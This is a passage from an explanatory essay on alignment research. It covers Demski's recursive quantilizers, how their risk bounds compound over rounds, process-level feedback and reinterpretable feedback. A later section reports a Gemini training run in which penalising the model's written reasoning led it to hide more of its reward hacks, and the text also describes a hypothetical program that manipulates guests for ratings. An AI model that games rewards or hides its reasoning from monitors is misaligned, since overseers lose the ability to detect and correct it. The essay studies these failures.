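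People could reject such candidates directly in the starting distribution, but they would have to find each one. Feedback on a later candidate spreads to whatever selected it, but nothing selected the starting candidates, so rejecting one can't teach the system to distrust others of the same kind. The only solution Demski could see was to have the system hold beliefs directly about stationary distributions, as if the process had started in one. A harmful candidate at the start would then be present at every later stage, and feedback against it would also count against whatever selects it. But nobody knows how to find stationary distributions without running the candidates, some of which may be dangerous to run.

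### Systems that question one another

Demski's *Recursive Quantilizers II* (December 2020) revises the model to fix both faults. The candidates are now question-answering systems. A user can ask one which hotel to book, and the procedure can query it for a value function that evaluates such systems or for a safe distribution from which to choose new ones.

People supply the first safe distribution and the first loss. That loss can be crude and might just add up the explicit marks people have given, ignoring their remarks and the context. Quantilizing with these human inputs produces a first generation of systems, which supply the inputs for the next round. Later systems are supposed to propose better losses, which take account of remarks such as "weird" and of who made them. Two independently drawn systems provide the value function and the safe distribution, so no system judges itself.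 Demski has no new proposal for the fraction, which could stay fixed or come from a third system.

The human loss draws on three kinds of data:

- many examples of people answering questions, which supply most of the general knowledge;
- systems that people have labelled "ok" or "bad" after inspecting their code, including simple ones built to show bad behaviour;
- records of systems at work, in which people have marked the bad steps.

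People now judge the starting candidates directly, before those candidates can influence anything. They can mark down a system whose code secretly favours a hotel chain, even if its bookings look fine. They can also mark down systems that fail to penalise such code in others, and systems that fail to penalise that failure. Later generations can read the original feedback less literally, which is Demski's answer to the fixed translation.

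The full version would need unlimited computing power. Demski's practical version alternates between quantilizing to get a better distribution of systems and training a model to produce similar systems with less computation. If the copying were perfect, the result would approach the same stationary distribution as the full version.

It is easy to run the practical version too far on too little data. With hardly any human input, the systems learn too little to pursue anything coherent and probably produce nonsense. A moderate amount could produce capable, harmful systems. Demski hopes that with enough input, the process would reach good results however long it ran, but nobody knows how much is enough. People would also want to add feedback while the systems are improving, when the systems may already be dismissing some of it. Early in training, Demski would restart from scratch whenever new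 feedback arrived.

### How it differs from iterated amplification

Demski's second model resembles iterated amplification, a proposal by Paul Christiano in which a person answers hard questions with the help of an AI model, and a new model learns to imitate the two together. The person then works with the new model, and the cycle repeats. The ideal behind it is "HCH", short for "humans consulting HCH", in which a person can pass parts of a question to copies of themselves, who can do the same.

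Both proposals leave the hard philosophical questions to the system instead of answering them in advance. In iterated amplification, a human decides at every stage how to use the system's abilities. This may make the system easier to correct, but it limits the system to what a person can plan and break into parts. Recursive quantilization instead starts by imitating human reasoning, then lets the systems replace it with anything they judge better by standards descended from human ones.

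Some readers asked whether these improved standards could be given as advice to the human in HCH. Demski thinks this would not quite work, because that human must follow restrictions to stay safe, such as never simulating an unrestricted search through a large set of hypotheses. Nobody has yet written the full list of these restrictions, which would have to keep HCH safe without making it too weak. In a comment on *Learning Normativity*, Demski adds that people who noticed a systematic flaw in how HCH reasons would have no systematic way to correct it.

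The difference matters most for what Christiano calls inaccessible information, which a model may contain but nobody can train it to output. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, might have represented what the writer of a sentence was thinking, but its developers could not check such an answer, so they could not train it to give one. A safe HCH could not use concepts that no human understands, so a less careful system that could use them might outcompete it. Recursive quantilization would train its systems on large amounts of data, as ordinary machine learning does, so it might use such concepts if they met its standards.

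Demski argues that if this approach can't use some piece of information, no human-approved reasoning can justify using it, and no robustly aligned method could do better. That conclusion requires the process to find everything that human-approved reasoning would justify, so it isn't assured if the process stops early for safety or drifts towards worse standards.

### How the risk bound disappears

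Demski's strongest reason for doubting the scheme is that it repeats quantilization, whose safety guarantee covers only one use. A quantilizer makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the safe distribution. If the probability of catastrophe under the safe distribution is c, the quantilizer's probability of catastrophe is therefore at most c/q. With c = 0.001 and q = 0.1, the bound is 0.01. If the result serves as the safe distribution for a second round, the bound rises to 0.1. After a third round it is 1, so it no longer limits the risk.

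| Rounds of quantilization | Bound with q = 0.1 | Bound with q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.008 |
| 9 | None | 0.512 |
| 10 | None | None |

Optimising more gently only delays the problem, because recursive quantilization is supposed to continue until nothing changes. The bound describes the worst case, in which V ranks the catastrophes highest, as it does with the fake hotel. An assistant that quantilizes three times with the same scores keeps the best 100 bookings, then the best ten, then the best one, which is the fake hotel.

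Repeated mild selection by one fixed score is therefore strong optimisation. Engineers use it for that purpose in the cross-entropy method, a powerful search tool for control problems that repeatedly samples solutions and concentrates on the highest-scoring percentage of them (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013, *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*).

In recursive quantilization, by contrast, the scores change. If the second generation of systems can recognise invented reviews, it will give the fake hotel a low score, and the danger will fall instead of rising. Demski hopes for a proof along these lines, in which each round very probably improves both the value functions and the safe distributions. Later rounds could then detect catastrophes that earlier ones could avoid only by not optimising too hard. If the risk were 0.01 in the first round and halved each round after that,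 the total risk over endless rounds would be at most 0.02.

To keep the second round's risk to 0.005 with q = 0.1, its safe distribution must have a catastrophe probability of at most 0.0005. If the first round left a probability of 0.01, better detection would have to cut that probability by 95% before the second round began. Demski could not see how to show that detection would improve enough.

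### Drift and narrow targets

Randomness is also more dangerous inside the tree than in a single choice. If an ordinary quantilizer picks a mediocre hotel, the harm is limited to that booking. In the tree, one poor value function can select a poor system, which supplies a poor input to the next round, and the procedure doesn't necessarily correct the error.

Suppose one starting input in 1,000 is bad and a single bad input always spoils the result. If each selection takes two inputs, a system after ten rounds depends on 1,024 starting inputs, and there is a 64% chance that at least one is bad. Under the majority rule in the toy version, the share of bad candidates would instead fall from 0.1% to about 0.0003% in a single round. For the scheme to work, S has to supply candidates that are good enough from the start to correct one another's mistakes.

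Demski doubts that people could design such a safe distribution. The first selection must find a system that fits the human data very closely, because a loose fit could lead the process to different values. Suppose only one candidate in a million fits well enough, so q must be about 0.000001. If ten in a million have some other coherent set of values that would be catastrophic, c is 0.00001 and the bound c/q is 10, so the guarantee fails in the first round.

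In a comment under the post, Demski suggests some repairs. The safe distribution could contain only small modifications of a system that is already good, so quantilization would only have to improve a good system rather than find one. Each new system would have to beat its predecessors on several measures at once and have perhaps half their chance of catastrophe, and the process would stop when it could no longer meet these conditions.

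However, it is hard to define a small modification. Networks with similar weights might have opposite values. Even systems that answer nearly every question alike might disagree about which value function their successors should have, so the designers would also need to compare the answers of the successors and of the generation after them. The earlier systems would also estimate the chance of catastrophe, and one bad estimate could itself cause a catastrophe.

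Demski had other reasons to doubt that quantilizers were the right starting point:

- Each round rebuilds the idea of good reasoning from the previous round's principles. Nothing ensures that the results are consistent over time, so someone might be able to offer the system a series of bets that it accepts one by one and is certain to lose on overall.
- A quantilizer selects one system at a time, which makes it awkward to combine several partial experts, such as one on prices and another on noise.
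- The approach puts optimisation at the centre and says little about how a system should form beliefs or learn from new information.

Rohin Shah, who discussed the proposal with Demski in the comments, doubts that developers need one method that works at every level of capability. He would rather have methods whose failures people can notice and fix as systems improve. For example, a system could act freely only in situations on an approved list and follow a safe, simple policy everywhere else, while people gradually lengthened the list. Demski replied that developers might misjudge how capable a system is. GPT-3 imitated many different people, so no single imitation showed everything it could do. If developers can measure capability reliably, Shah's approach looks much easier to carry out, although people would still need a good standard for what belongs on the list.

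### Two other proposals

*Value learning in the absence of ground truth* (2024) compares recursive quantilizers with two proposals from philosophy. It starts from the view that people have no single, fixed set of values for a machine to find, and looks for methods that lead to good behaviour while staying open to changes in values.

Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms propose one account of how people settle conflicts when they have no common scale for comparing what each stands to gain. Suppose Alice and Bob both want the last room in a lighthouse. Each estimates the difference the room makes to Alice divided by the difference it makes to Bob. Alice puts this ratio at 2 and Bob puts it at 0.5. They take turns moving their estimates closer together until they agree. If they meet at 1.2, Alice gets the room, and if they meet at 0.8, Bob does. The ratio they settle on is a convention that could have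 been different, not a correct answer they discovered.

The other comes from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew and concerns a person whose values change over time. Pettigrew combines the beliefs and values of the person's past, present and future selves, giving more weight to past selves who made sacrifices and to future selves who share more of the person's present outlook. One example in the 2024 post is how much of their income someone should save for retirement.

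| Choice | Value to future self | Value to present self | Value to past self | Average with equal weights | Average if the future self counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save 15% | 10 | 6 | 3 | 6.33 | 7.25 |
| Save 10% | 4 | 9 | 7 | 6.67 | 6.00 |

The choice depends on the weights, which Pettigrew leaves to the person making the decision.

The post ranks Demski's proposal as the most promising of the three because it includes both a way to improve standards and a way to keep revising them. Narens and Skyrms's method can settle on a bad convention. For example, two people who could safely rob a bank might agree to do so, since nobody else's interests enter the calculation. Pettigrew's method would give weight to a future self with authoritarian values. However, only Narens and Skyrms directly address how to compare different people's gains, and the post recommends that recursive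 quantilizers include a solution to this problem.

This ranking assumes that each round of quantilization improves on the last. Demski hoped to prove this but could not, so the comparison mainly shows that recursive quantilization has the right aims. The other two proposals are not meant to improve people's values, but they specify how to reach a decision from the values people have.

The 2024 post describes Demski's model as the hardest of the three to code and announces a small experiment on all of them. No results seem to have appeared, and nobody appears to have implemented recursive quantilizers in any form. Carey's experiments tested only ordinary quantilizers, with one round of selection and a fixed reward. Demski's series *Pointing at Normativity* contains no third version of the model, and its later posts cover meaning, agency and feedback.

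## How feedback at one level informs the others

A hotel guest can tell an assistant that a booking was a mistake, and could probably explain what they meant by "weird". Few guests have views on how the assistant should choose between methods of learning what words mean. People can give feedback on only a few levels, so a machine that learns at many levels has to use what it learns at one to inform the others. Demski argues in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* that the machine would otherwise remain very uncertain about the upper levels, which would make learning at the lower levels almost impossible too. The learner that couldn't tell whether β was 1 or −1 had this problem, no matter how often the user picked A.

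### Learning the general rule first

Children face a similar problem when they learn words, and they sometimes learn a word from a single example. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) explains this with "overhypotheses", a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An overhypothesis is abstract knowledge that determines which specific hypotheses a learner will consider.

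In Goodman's example, someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that each bag's marbles are either all black or all white. They then draw one black marble from a new bag. A single marble would normally be little evidence about the rest, but the earlier bags suggest that every bag has just one colour, so the other marbles in this one are probably black.

The model that Kemp and colleagues built for this learns at two levels at once. At level 1 it learns the share of black marbles in each bag. At level 2 it learns m, the average share of black marbles across the stack, and a, which describes how mixed the individual bags are. When a is close to 0, almost every bag has a single colour. When a is large, every bag has about the same mixture as the whole stack. If the learner knew a and m, then after drawing one black marble from a new bag it would predict

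P(next marble is black) = (a × m + 1) / (a + 1)

The model's initial estimates are about 1 for a and about 0.5 for m, which give a prediction of 0.75. A version that can't learn at level 2 makes this prediction whatever the earlier bags contained. After ten all-white bags and ten all-black ones, the full model predicts 0.99. The formula gives 0.99 when a is 0.02, so the twenty earlier bags have made one marble almost as informative as a handful.

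The model also learns when not to generalise. If the earlier bags are between 10% and 40% black, it learns that m is about 0.25 and that a is large. With a = 14, which roughly matches that spread, one black marble raises the prediction only from 0.25 to 0.30.

The same model could help the hotel assistant. Each bag is a guest, and each marble is one use of the word "weird", black if the guest meant "bad" and white if they meant "unusual". If earlier guests each used the word consistently, the assistant can learn what a new guest means by it from one clear case. If earlier guests each switched between meanings, one case should hardly affect how the assistant reads the new guest's next remark.

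A learner can learn something about bags in general without first understanding several of them. Kemp and colleagues show this by dividing 64 marbles among the bags in different ways.

| Marbles drawn | What the model learns about each bag | What it learns about how mixed bags are |
|---|---|---|
| 32 from each of 2 single-colour bags | A lot | Little |
| 2 from each of 32 single-colour bags | A fair amount | A lot |
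| 1 from each of 64 bags | Little | Nothing |
| 2 from each of 32 bags, with 22 mixed pairs | Little | A lot |

In the last row, the model assigns a fairly high probability to bags being generally mixed, but its predictions about the contents of any particular bag are uncertain. For a fixed number of marbles, drawing two from as many bags as possible is the best way to teach the model that each bag contains marbles of a single colour.

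Kemp and colleagues compare their model with an experiment on 17-month-old children. Over eight weeks, the children learned names for four new kinds of object, each from two examples with the same shape but different sizes, colours and textures. The experimenters then showed the children an unfamiliar object and asked them to find another of the same kind among three choices. The children chose the one with the same shape 70% of the time, and 65% in a repeat of the experiment. Children don't normally generalise this way even at 19 months. The training also increased how many object names the children used outside the laboratory. Children who saw the same objects without names didn't learn to generalise by shape, and the model predicts this failure only if those children hadn't realised which objects belonged together.

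### The blessing of abstraction

The cognitive scientist Noah Goodman, with Ullman and Tenenbaum, found the same effect for much more abstract knowledge in *Learning a Theory of Causality* (2010). Their simulated learner observed 50 systems of four variables each and had to work out which variables caused which. It also had to learn general laws of causation, such as that an intervention from outside a system has no causes inside it. It chose among 691 theories, each combining up to five laws from a list of eleven.

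In most of 100 runs, the learner found the correct theory with fewer than 30 observations of each system, often before it worked out the individual systems. With about 60 observations of each system, it identified their causes as well as a learner that started with the correct theory. Goodman and colleagues call this "the blessing of abstraction", and it occurs because every system provides evidence about the general laws, while most of the evidence about one system comes from that system alone. Learning from only five systems was very slow, even with the same total number of observations.

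However, the researchers helped the learner by generating the observations from one of the theories on its list and by giving it a feature that marked which variables were interventions. It still learned quickly when features marked only half of the interventions, but extremely slowly when none were marked.

A value learner needs similar help because it can't see what people value as it can see a marble's colour. Suppose every user values either A or B, and β is the same for everybody, either 1 or −1. If the learner has no idea which option more people value, a thousand users reveal no more about the sign of β than one user does. But suppose it knows from another source that 80% of people value A. If ten users then make three picks each, and eight always pick A while two always pick B, the probability that β = 1 rises from 50% to 99.9%.

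This also changes how the learner interprets the next user's choices. If that user picks B three times, the probability that they value B is 83%. Without the evidence from the other ten users, it would have stayed at 20%. Evidence about people in general can therefore improve how the learner interprets one person's choices, provided the learner already has some information that separates values from mistakes.

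Kleiman-Weiner (2017) applies hierarchical Bayesian learning to moral values. On this account, people's moral theories are weights on abstract principles, which determine how much they count other people's interests in their decisions. An observer can infer these weights from behaviour. A child who sees an adult share food with a stranger could then predict how the adult would divide money, because the same principle covers both.

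All of these learners start with some assumptions. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that somebody must supply the prior at the top level and specify how each level produces the one below. They would like to add levels until the knowledge at the top is simple enough that it could plausibly be innate. For a value learner, the equivalent would be a top-level assumption simple enough that its designers were unlikely to get it wrong.

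Demski's favourite example of a simple assumption that helps at many levels is Occam's razor. A preference for simpler explanations is useful for judging value functions, ways of learning value functions, and so on up the levels. Jérémy asks what would give the system feedback on how it applies the razor. If all the levels rely on the same lesson, any mistake in it affects them all. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simplicity can't pick out a person's real values even at the lowest level, so Demski expects a learner to need other information as well.

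### Feedback on reasoning

Process-level feedback, which concerns how a system reached an answer, could apply at every level. A guest might approve of a hotel booking but object to the assistant's reason for choosing the hotel, which was that previous guests rarely complained. The same objection would apply to how the assistant judges value functions if it also prefers those that produce the fewest complaints.

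Demski argues that some faults can't be corrected by feedback on answers alone. Suppose one program inside the assistant models what guests enjoy, and another models what makes them leave high ratings. The second may well predict ratings better, because it can account for refunds and flattery. More ratings will therefore strengthen it, even though it leads the assistant to manipulate guests. A person who can see how both programs work can reject the second without finding a rating it predicts wrongly.

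When a person rejects a program, a Bayesian learner can set its probability to zero and rescale the others so that they add up to one. Suppose four programs each have a probability of 0.25, and two of them begin with the same code for predicting ratings. If a person finds one of these two harmful and deletes it, the remaining three each rise to 0.333. The other program in the pair therefore becomes more probable, although it should be more suspect because it shares the deleted program's code.

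To do better, the learner needs beliefs about what makes a program harmful. Suppose each beginning has a 20% chance of being faulty, and that 90% of programs with a faulty beginning are harmful, compared with 10% of the rest. If a program turns out to be harmful, the chance that its beginning is faulty rises from 20% to 69%, and the chance that its sibling is harmful rises from 26% to 65%. The learner can then multiply each program's probability by its chance of being harmless.

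| Program | Probability at first | After plain deletion | After deletion with beliefs about beginnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rejected program | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Its sibling | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.190 |
| Third program | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.405 |
| Fourth program | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.405 |

This matters because people can't inspect every program a powerful learner might consider. Demski's example is Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian method that considers every possible program. Although it groups programs by their beginnings, deleting one program doesn't count as evidence against the rest of its group. The deletion removes only that program's share of the probability, and the others in the group gain.

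Solomonoff induction has guarantees about how well it will predict its observations, but none about how well it will learn from feedback on its own hypotheses. In *Four Motivations*, Demski considers this lack a large gap in Bayesian learning theory.

### Why a supervisor is not enough

The beliefs about beginnings in the last column form a second level, used to judge the programs on the first. Designers could have the machine learn this level too, by considering many possible judges and favouring those that agree with people's verdicts. But a judge is also a program, and it is just as likely to be harmful as the programs it judges.

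Suppose two judges have agreed with every verdict people have given so far, but one of them would approve any program that favours a certain hotel chain. If people haven't yet seen such a program, their verdicts can't distinguish the two judges. Someone who read the biased judge's code might notice the exception, but a two-level system has no way to use that discovery. A third level could evaluate the judges, but there would be no level above it to evaluate it.

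Demski therefore asks for whole-process feedback. *Recursive Quantilizers II* defines this to mean that people must be able to give process-level feedback about any part of the system that can adapt its behaviour, including the part that carries out their feedback. Feedback on a thought should also cover every step that produced it. If the assistant favours a hotel chain because a faulty judge approved a faulty program, a complaint about the booking process should count against both the judge and the program.

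One reader of *Four Motivations* thought this might not be very hard, because the system could keep a log of its thoughts and one component could read the log and modify the system, sometimes including itself. The reader guessed that a couple of people working part-time could solve the problem in a few years. Demski agreed that solving it needn't take long but thought it was unclear how such a system should update its beliefs. Each hypothesis would also propose a way of evaluating hypotheses, so the system's trust in a hypothesis could depend on how much it already trusted that hypothesis.

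New evidence adds a further complication because it could change a program's probability indirectly. Suppose a guest's complaint lowers the probability of one program, and that program had been the main critic of another. The second program might now gain probability, even if it predicted the complaint no better than other programs did. Ordinary Bayesian updating adjusts probabilities only by how well each hypothesis predicted the evidence, so it seems to rule out this indirect effect. Demski also wants the system to meet several other requirements, and solutions that work separately may not work together.

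In another approach, a person oversees the model with help from an earlier version of it. Developers would train the model on that person's verdicts and also train it to give similar verdicts. Better judgement in one version would then help people supervise the next. Demski thought this could be one form of the idea, but wanted a formal theory that limits how many mistakes the learner can make.

Even a good theory would depend on whether people could see how the system reasons. Demski describes the aim as designing the system people would want if they had "magical transparency tools". Without such tools, people have to rely on indirect signs of the system's reasoning.

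### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers an obvious place to apply process-level feedback. Google discovered by accident that this feedback can cause problems. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or reward hacking, also applied to a model's written reasoning.

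Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the measurements, which Cheng quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions that are associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Words about hacking in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

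Suppose the model made 100 hacks at the start and the actual number rose by the same 26%. Undisclosed hacks would then have risen from 11 to 46, while disclosed ones fell from 89 to 80. A developer who counted only words about hacking would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, although it had grown.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the use of words about hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The run was small and separate from any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

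The penalty applied to the model's account of its reasoning, which is another output, so the model could avoid the penalty by changing the account without changing its behaviour. It seems to have generalised from the feedback, as Demski would want, but it learned to mention hacks less often instead of avoiding them. In the example with four programs, this would be like rejecting any program that contained the word "ratings" and ending up with programs that used another word for the same thing.

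How easily a model can do this depends partly on how well it can control what it writes while reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control of this kind, but nobody knew when it came out because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet. Feedback on written reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for feedback on the computation behind it, and penalising the text can also destroy a useful way of catching bad behaviour.

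### Shah's case for fewer levels

Rohin Shah, who preferred methods whose failures people can notice and fix, also doubts that a machine needs to learn at every level. To him, Demski's scheme seems to depend on people giving good process-level feedback at arbitrarily high levels. When people think abstractly, they often overlook what would be obvious in a particular case. For example, a guest might endorse the rule "always trust what I say over what I do" and forget that they often say things they don't mean until the assistant books a 6 a.m. yoga retreat.

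Shah also thinks that a fixed way of reading feedback could be good enough. The Boltzmann model is certainly wrong about people, but he suspects that it succeeds because it treats feedback as uncertain. It assumes that people are more likely to choose better options but could choose any of them, so one mistake doesn't do too much damage. Similarly, a system that had learned a reasonable idea of being helpful might not need perfect instructions about how to become more helpful.

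He argues that the rule used in training and the resulting model can interpret people differently. The Boltzmann model, which turns people's comparisons of a language model's answers into rewards, contains no information about language. But if people prefer answers that respond to what they meant, the trained language model may learn to interpret instructions sensibly. It can then apply the same skill to a request for a hotel, a remark about an earlier request or a comment on how it interprets remarks, just as one human brain deals with all three.

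Shah accepts that such training can fail, because the network may learn something other than the intended concept. He considers this the main problem, but thinks it may have little to do with levels. A network that has learned the wrong concept of "helpful" will apply it at every level, and a complicated scheme for collecting feedback at level six wouldn't obviously help.

### Demski's case for all of them

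Demski agrees that people would have to provide useful information at a fair number of levels, but distinguishes a system that can accept feedback at any level from one that requires it at every level. Bayes' rule can update on any proposition, and nobody objects to it on the grounds that people observe only a few kinds of fact. A system that accepts feedback at every level would also have no top level where mistakes could never be corrected.

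Shah asked whether Demski would be content with a limit of five levels if people couldn't comment on the sixth. Demski's answer depends on why they couldn't. If people merely can't keep six levels in mind at once, the system should try to reason as if it had the feedback they would give with better memories. It shouldn't just imitate how they handle the sixth level, because that would copy their confusion.

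Lower levels could provide some of the missing information. If someone regularly reasons in a certain way, that is some evidence that they approve of it. The system would also have to learn when this inference fails, using cases where people have habits they don't endorse. A guest who always books the first hotel on the list may think this is a sensible way to choose, or may be embarrassed by it.

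Feedback could also spread because one compact system has to answer questions at every level. Suppose people tell it that a certain method of learning values is too trusting. This affects other levels in several ways:

- Systems that make the same mistake lose out in the next round, and they probably make it for reasons that also affect their answers at other levels.
- The correction is an example of good judgement about methods of learning, so it helps to train the level above.
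- Each higher level should approve of the level below it, which means that it should favour judges capable of making this correction.

This argument is plausible for neural networks, whose parts often serve several purposes, but shared parts don't ensure that the right lesson spreads. The penalised model in Google's run used one network both to solve problems and to describe its solutions, yet its descriptions changed more than its behaviour did.

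Demski's main argument, which also underlies the whole agenda, is that the same difficulties have appeared at every level researchers have tried to fix. Demski would therefore rather have a theory of all the levels than keep moving the problem up to the next one.

The Boltzmann model shows why a fixed way of reading evidence about values might fail later even if it works now. With a positive β, the option people choose most often is always treated as the one they value most. Suppose a booking site hides a fee, and 70% of guests choose the more expensive of two otherwise identical rooms. With β = 1, the estimated value of the expensive room is higher by log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. A larger sample only makes this estimate more certain. Shah accepts this criticism and would update the model as systems become more capable, whereas Demski wants the machine to be able to correct the model itself.

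They also disagreed about early feedback. Shah said that if early feedback determines how a system reads later feedback, a bad start could teach it to ignore people. But if the order makes no difference, it is hard to see how early feedback could help the system read later feedback better. Demski replied that the system could keep all its feedback and start again from all of it whenever more arrived, so that every piece helped shape its first reading. Shah was not convinced that this removed the danger of a bad first reading, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

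By the end, Shah and Demski disagreed less than they had first seemed to. Shah agreed that a system should reason well at all levels and that a fixed limit would be a poor goal. He doubted that it needed a special scheme for collecting feedback at every level, and wanted to know what Demski's proposal would add to learning from comparisons. Demski answered that comparisons can't allow for errors people know they make, such as judging more harshly just before lunch. Demski also accepted that learning at all levels might be more than safety requires, and that the agenda might depend on solutions to other problems that would make it unnecessary.

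### What recent language models suggest

Shah's argument about training has held up fairly well. Developers still use comparisons and simple choice models to train chat assistants, and these assistants can usually understand loosely worded requests. But the assistants also learn a great deal about language from ordinary text before anyone collects comparisons, so this ability comes only partly from the comparisons.

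The flight-booking experiments by Qiu and colleagues (2025) and Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) are a more precise but narrower test. The model learned more from the ideal assistant's recommendations than from the correct flights, even though some of those recommendations were wrong for the traveller. This supports Shah's view that a fixed training rule can produce a much better interpreter. It also partly supports Demski, because the more useful examples showed how a good learner behaves while still unsure.

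But these travellers never chose carelessly, so the model never had to correct its teacher's interpretation of their choices. They also expressed their preferences only by choosing flights. When a guest asks for "somewhere a bit more fun than last time", the assistant has to work out what was wrong with the last hotel and whether "fun" means a bar or a beach. Success at learning from flight choices is only indirect evidence that a model can do this.

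Google's training run gives less support for relying on a fixed rule. The penalty never changed, and the model responded to it in a way nobody intended. Shah had warned about this kind of failure, and developers noticed it and traced it to the penalty, as his approach requires. They could do so because the solutions themselves also showed signs of hacking. If they had relied on the model's written reasoning, the penalty would have hidden much of the evidence of its own failure.

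The best evidence that people can help one level up is still *DeepSeekMath-V2*, in which experts' grades for a verifier's criticisms made those criticisms more accurate. Shah's worry about abstract feedback therefore doesn't apply equally to every task. But the experts had a particular proof in front of them and could check whether it contained the error the verifier described. A guest asked to rate two methods for learning what "weird" means would have much less information to judge by, unless the assistant showed them which hotels each method would book.

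## Feedback whose meaning can be revised

Guests will call hotels "weird" even if they can't judge a method for learning what the word means, and the assistant has to respond before it knows what they meant. It could keep the remark and interpret it later, but this is hard to do safely. The assistant needs some freedom to revise its reading of feedback, or it will be stuck with its early mistakes, but with unlimited freedom it may explain away every correction it disagrees with.

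In *Learning Normativity*, Demski assumes that any single piece of feedback might be wrong, and concludes that a system should accept uncertain feedback, which later evidence can outweigh. It should also accept reinterpretable feedback, whose meaning it can reconsider as it learns more about the people who gave it. Probability theory has well-developed tools for uncertain feedback, but they don't make feedback reinterpretable.

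### Uncertain feedback

In ordinary Bayesian updating, evidence is certain. If the assistant takes "the booking was good" as evidence, the probability of that statement becomes 1, and nothing the guest does later can lower it. A Jeffrey update, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, avoids this by moving the probability of a statement A to some chosen value q instead. The probability of any other statement B then becomes

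P(B | A) × q + P(B | not A) × (1 − q)

Suppose the assistant gives a probability q = 0.2 to the booking having been good. It expects the guest to rebook with probability 0.5 if the booking was good and 0.1 if it wasn't, so it puts the overall chance of rebooking at 0.18. Feedback that sets q to 0.9 raises that chance to 0.46.

Virtual evidence specifies only how strongly the feedback supports A. If the feedback is k times as likely when A is true as when A is false, then

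new odds of A = k × old odds of A

A probability of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4. Evidence with a strength of 4 to 1 makes the odds even, and the same evidence again makes them 4 to 1.

| Times the guest gives the feedback | Probability after Jeffrey updates to 0.9 | Probability after virtual evidence of 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

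With Jeffrey updates, whoever sets q must know what the assistant ought to believe after taking everything into account. If the assistant was already 95% sure the booking was good, favourable feedback with q = 0.9 would make it less sure. Demski expects choosing the right probabilities to be a big problem in practice. Virtual evidence requires only a direction and a strength, but it can count the same evidence twice. If a bad connection sends a message twice, the second copy should leave the assistant at 0.5, but virtual evidence will take it to 0.8.

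Soft labels are a similar tool in machine learning. A soft label might mark a picture as 90% likely to be a cat and 9% likely to be a dog. Because each label carries information about several categories, a system can learn more categories than it has examples.

### Misreading a whole class of feedback

Demski gives the example of a person whose feedback is less reliable right before lunch. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that a lighthouse booking was good, and the guest complains about it twice just before lunch. The designers have set the assistant to treat each complaint as 4-to-1 evidence against the booking, so the two complaints lower the probability to 20%. The assistant then learns that the guest reversed ten of twenty other pre-lunch verdicts after eating.

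This should make the assistant doubt the complaints about the lighthouse too, but neither Jeffrey's rule nor virtual evidence allows for that, because the reversals concern other hotels and the strength of each complaint was fixed when it arrived. The designers could add new evidence in the lighthouse's favour, but they would have to find and correct every other belief that a verdict given while hungry had affected.

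A learner does better if it also has beliefs about how accurate the feedback is. Suppose it starts out 90% sure that verdicts given before lunch are right 80% of the time, and gives the other 10% to the possibility that they are right only half the time. It assumes that verdicts given after lunch are right.

| What the assistant has learned | Probability that the booking was good, with fixed strengths | Probability with beliefs about pre-lunch verdicts |
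|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 80% |
| The guest complained twice before lunch | 20% | 29% |
| The guest reversed ten of twenty other pre-lunch verdicts | 20% | 76% |

The second learner can recover because it trusts the afternoon verdicts and treats them as known cases, like those designers use to calibrate a feedback model. But it can consider only two readings, and both are wrong if hunger makes this guest harsh about restaurants without affecting their other judgements. Demski therefore wants each piece of feedback to come with a "cloud of possible interpretations" rich enough to include explanations the designers hadn't thought of.

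Feedback should also remain useful when the system changes its categories. Suppose people have labelled thousands of foods as fruit or vegetable, and the system later decides that the distinction is useless both for classifying plants and for cooking. The labels still contain information, since somebody who calls a tomato a vegetable has probably revealed something about how they serve it. A Jeffrey update uses the label to change the probability of the statement "a tomato is a vegetable", which then changes other beliefs through conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a vegetable belongs in a salad. A system that drops the category loses that connection, so to keep the information it would have to return to the original label and work out what the person had noticed. Demski makes the same point about formal grammar, where feedback that uses grammatical categories should remain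 useful even if the system finds them less solid than people claimed.

Learning what feedback means is difficult in machine learning, which normally needs a fixed loss. An assistant that can learn how to interpret "weird" can lower its loss by changing its view of the guest instead of changing its bookings.

### Listening and reinterpreting

In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski divides the requirement for reinterpretable feedback into two parts. "Robust listening" means that people can always correct a system that has gone off course, so it never comes to ignore them entirely. "Arbitrary reinterpretation" means that the system can completely change how it interprets feedback, using a rich model of what people mean. The two are in tension because a system with an arbitrary model of what people mean can ignore anything they tell it.

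Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that a hotel suits a guest. Sincere guests complain after 90% of stays they dislike and 5% of stays they like. Teasing guests do the reverse. One version of the assistant assumes every guest is sincere, while another thinks there is a 10% chance that the guest is teasing.

| Complaints | Probability that the hotel suits the guest, assuming sincerity | Probability, allowing for teasing | Probability that the guest is teasing |
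|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 10% |
| 1 | 85% | 94% | 63% |
| 2 | 23% | 92% | 89% |
| 5 | Less than 0.01% | 92% | 92% |

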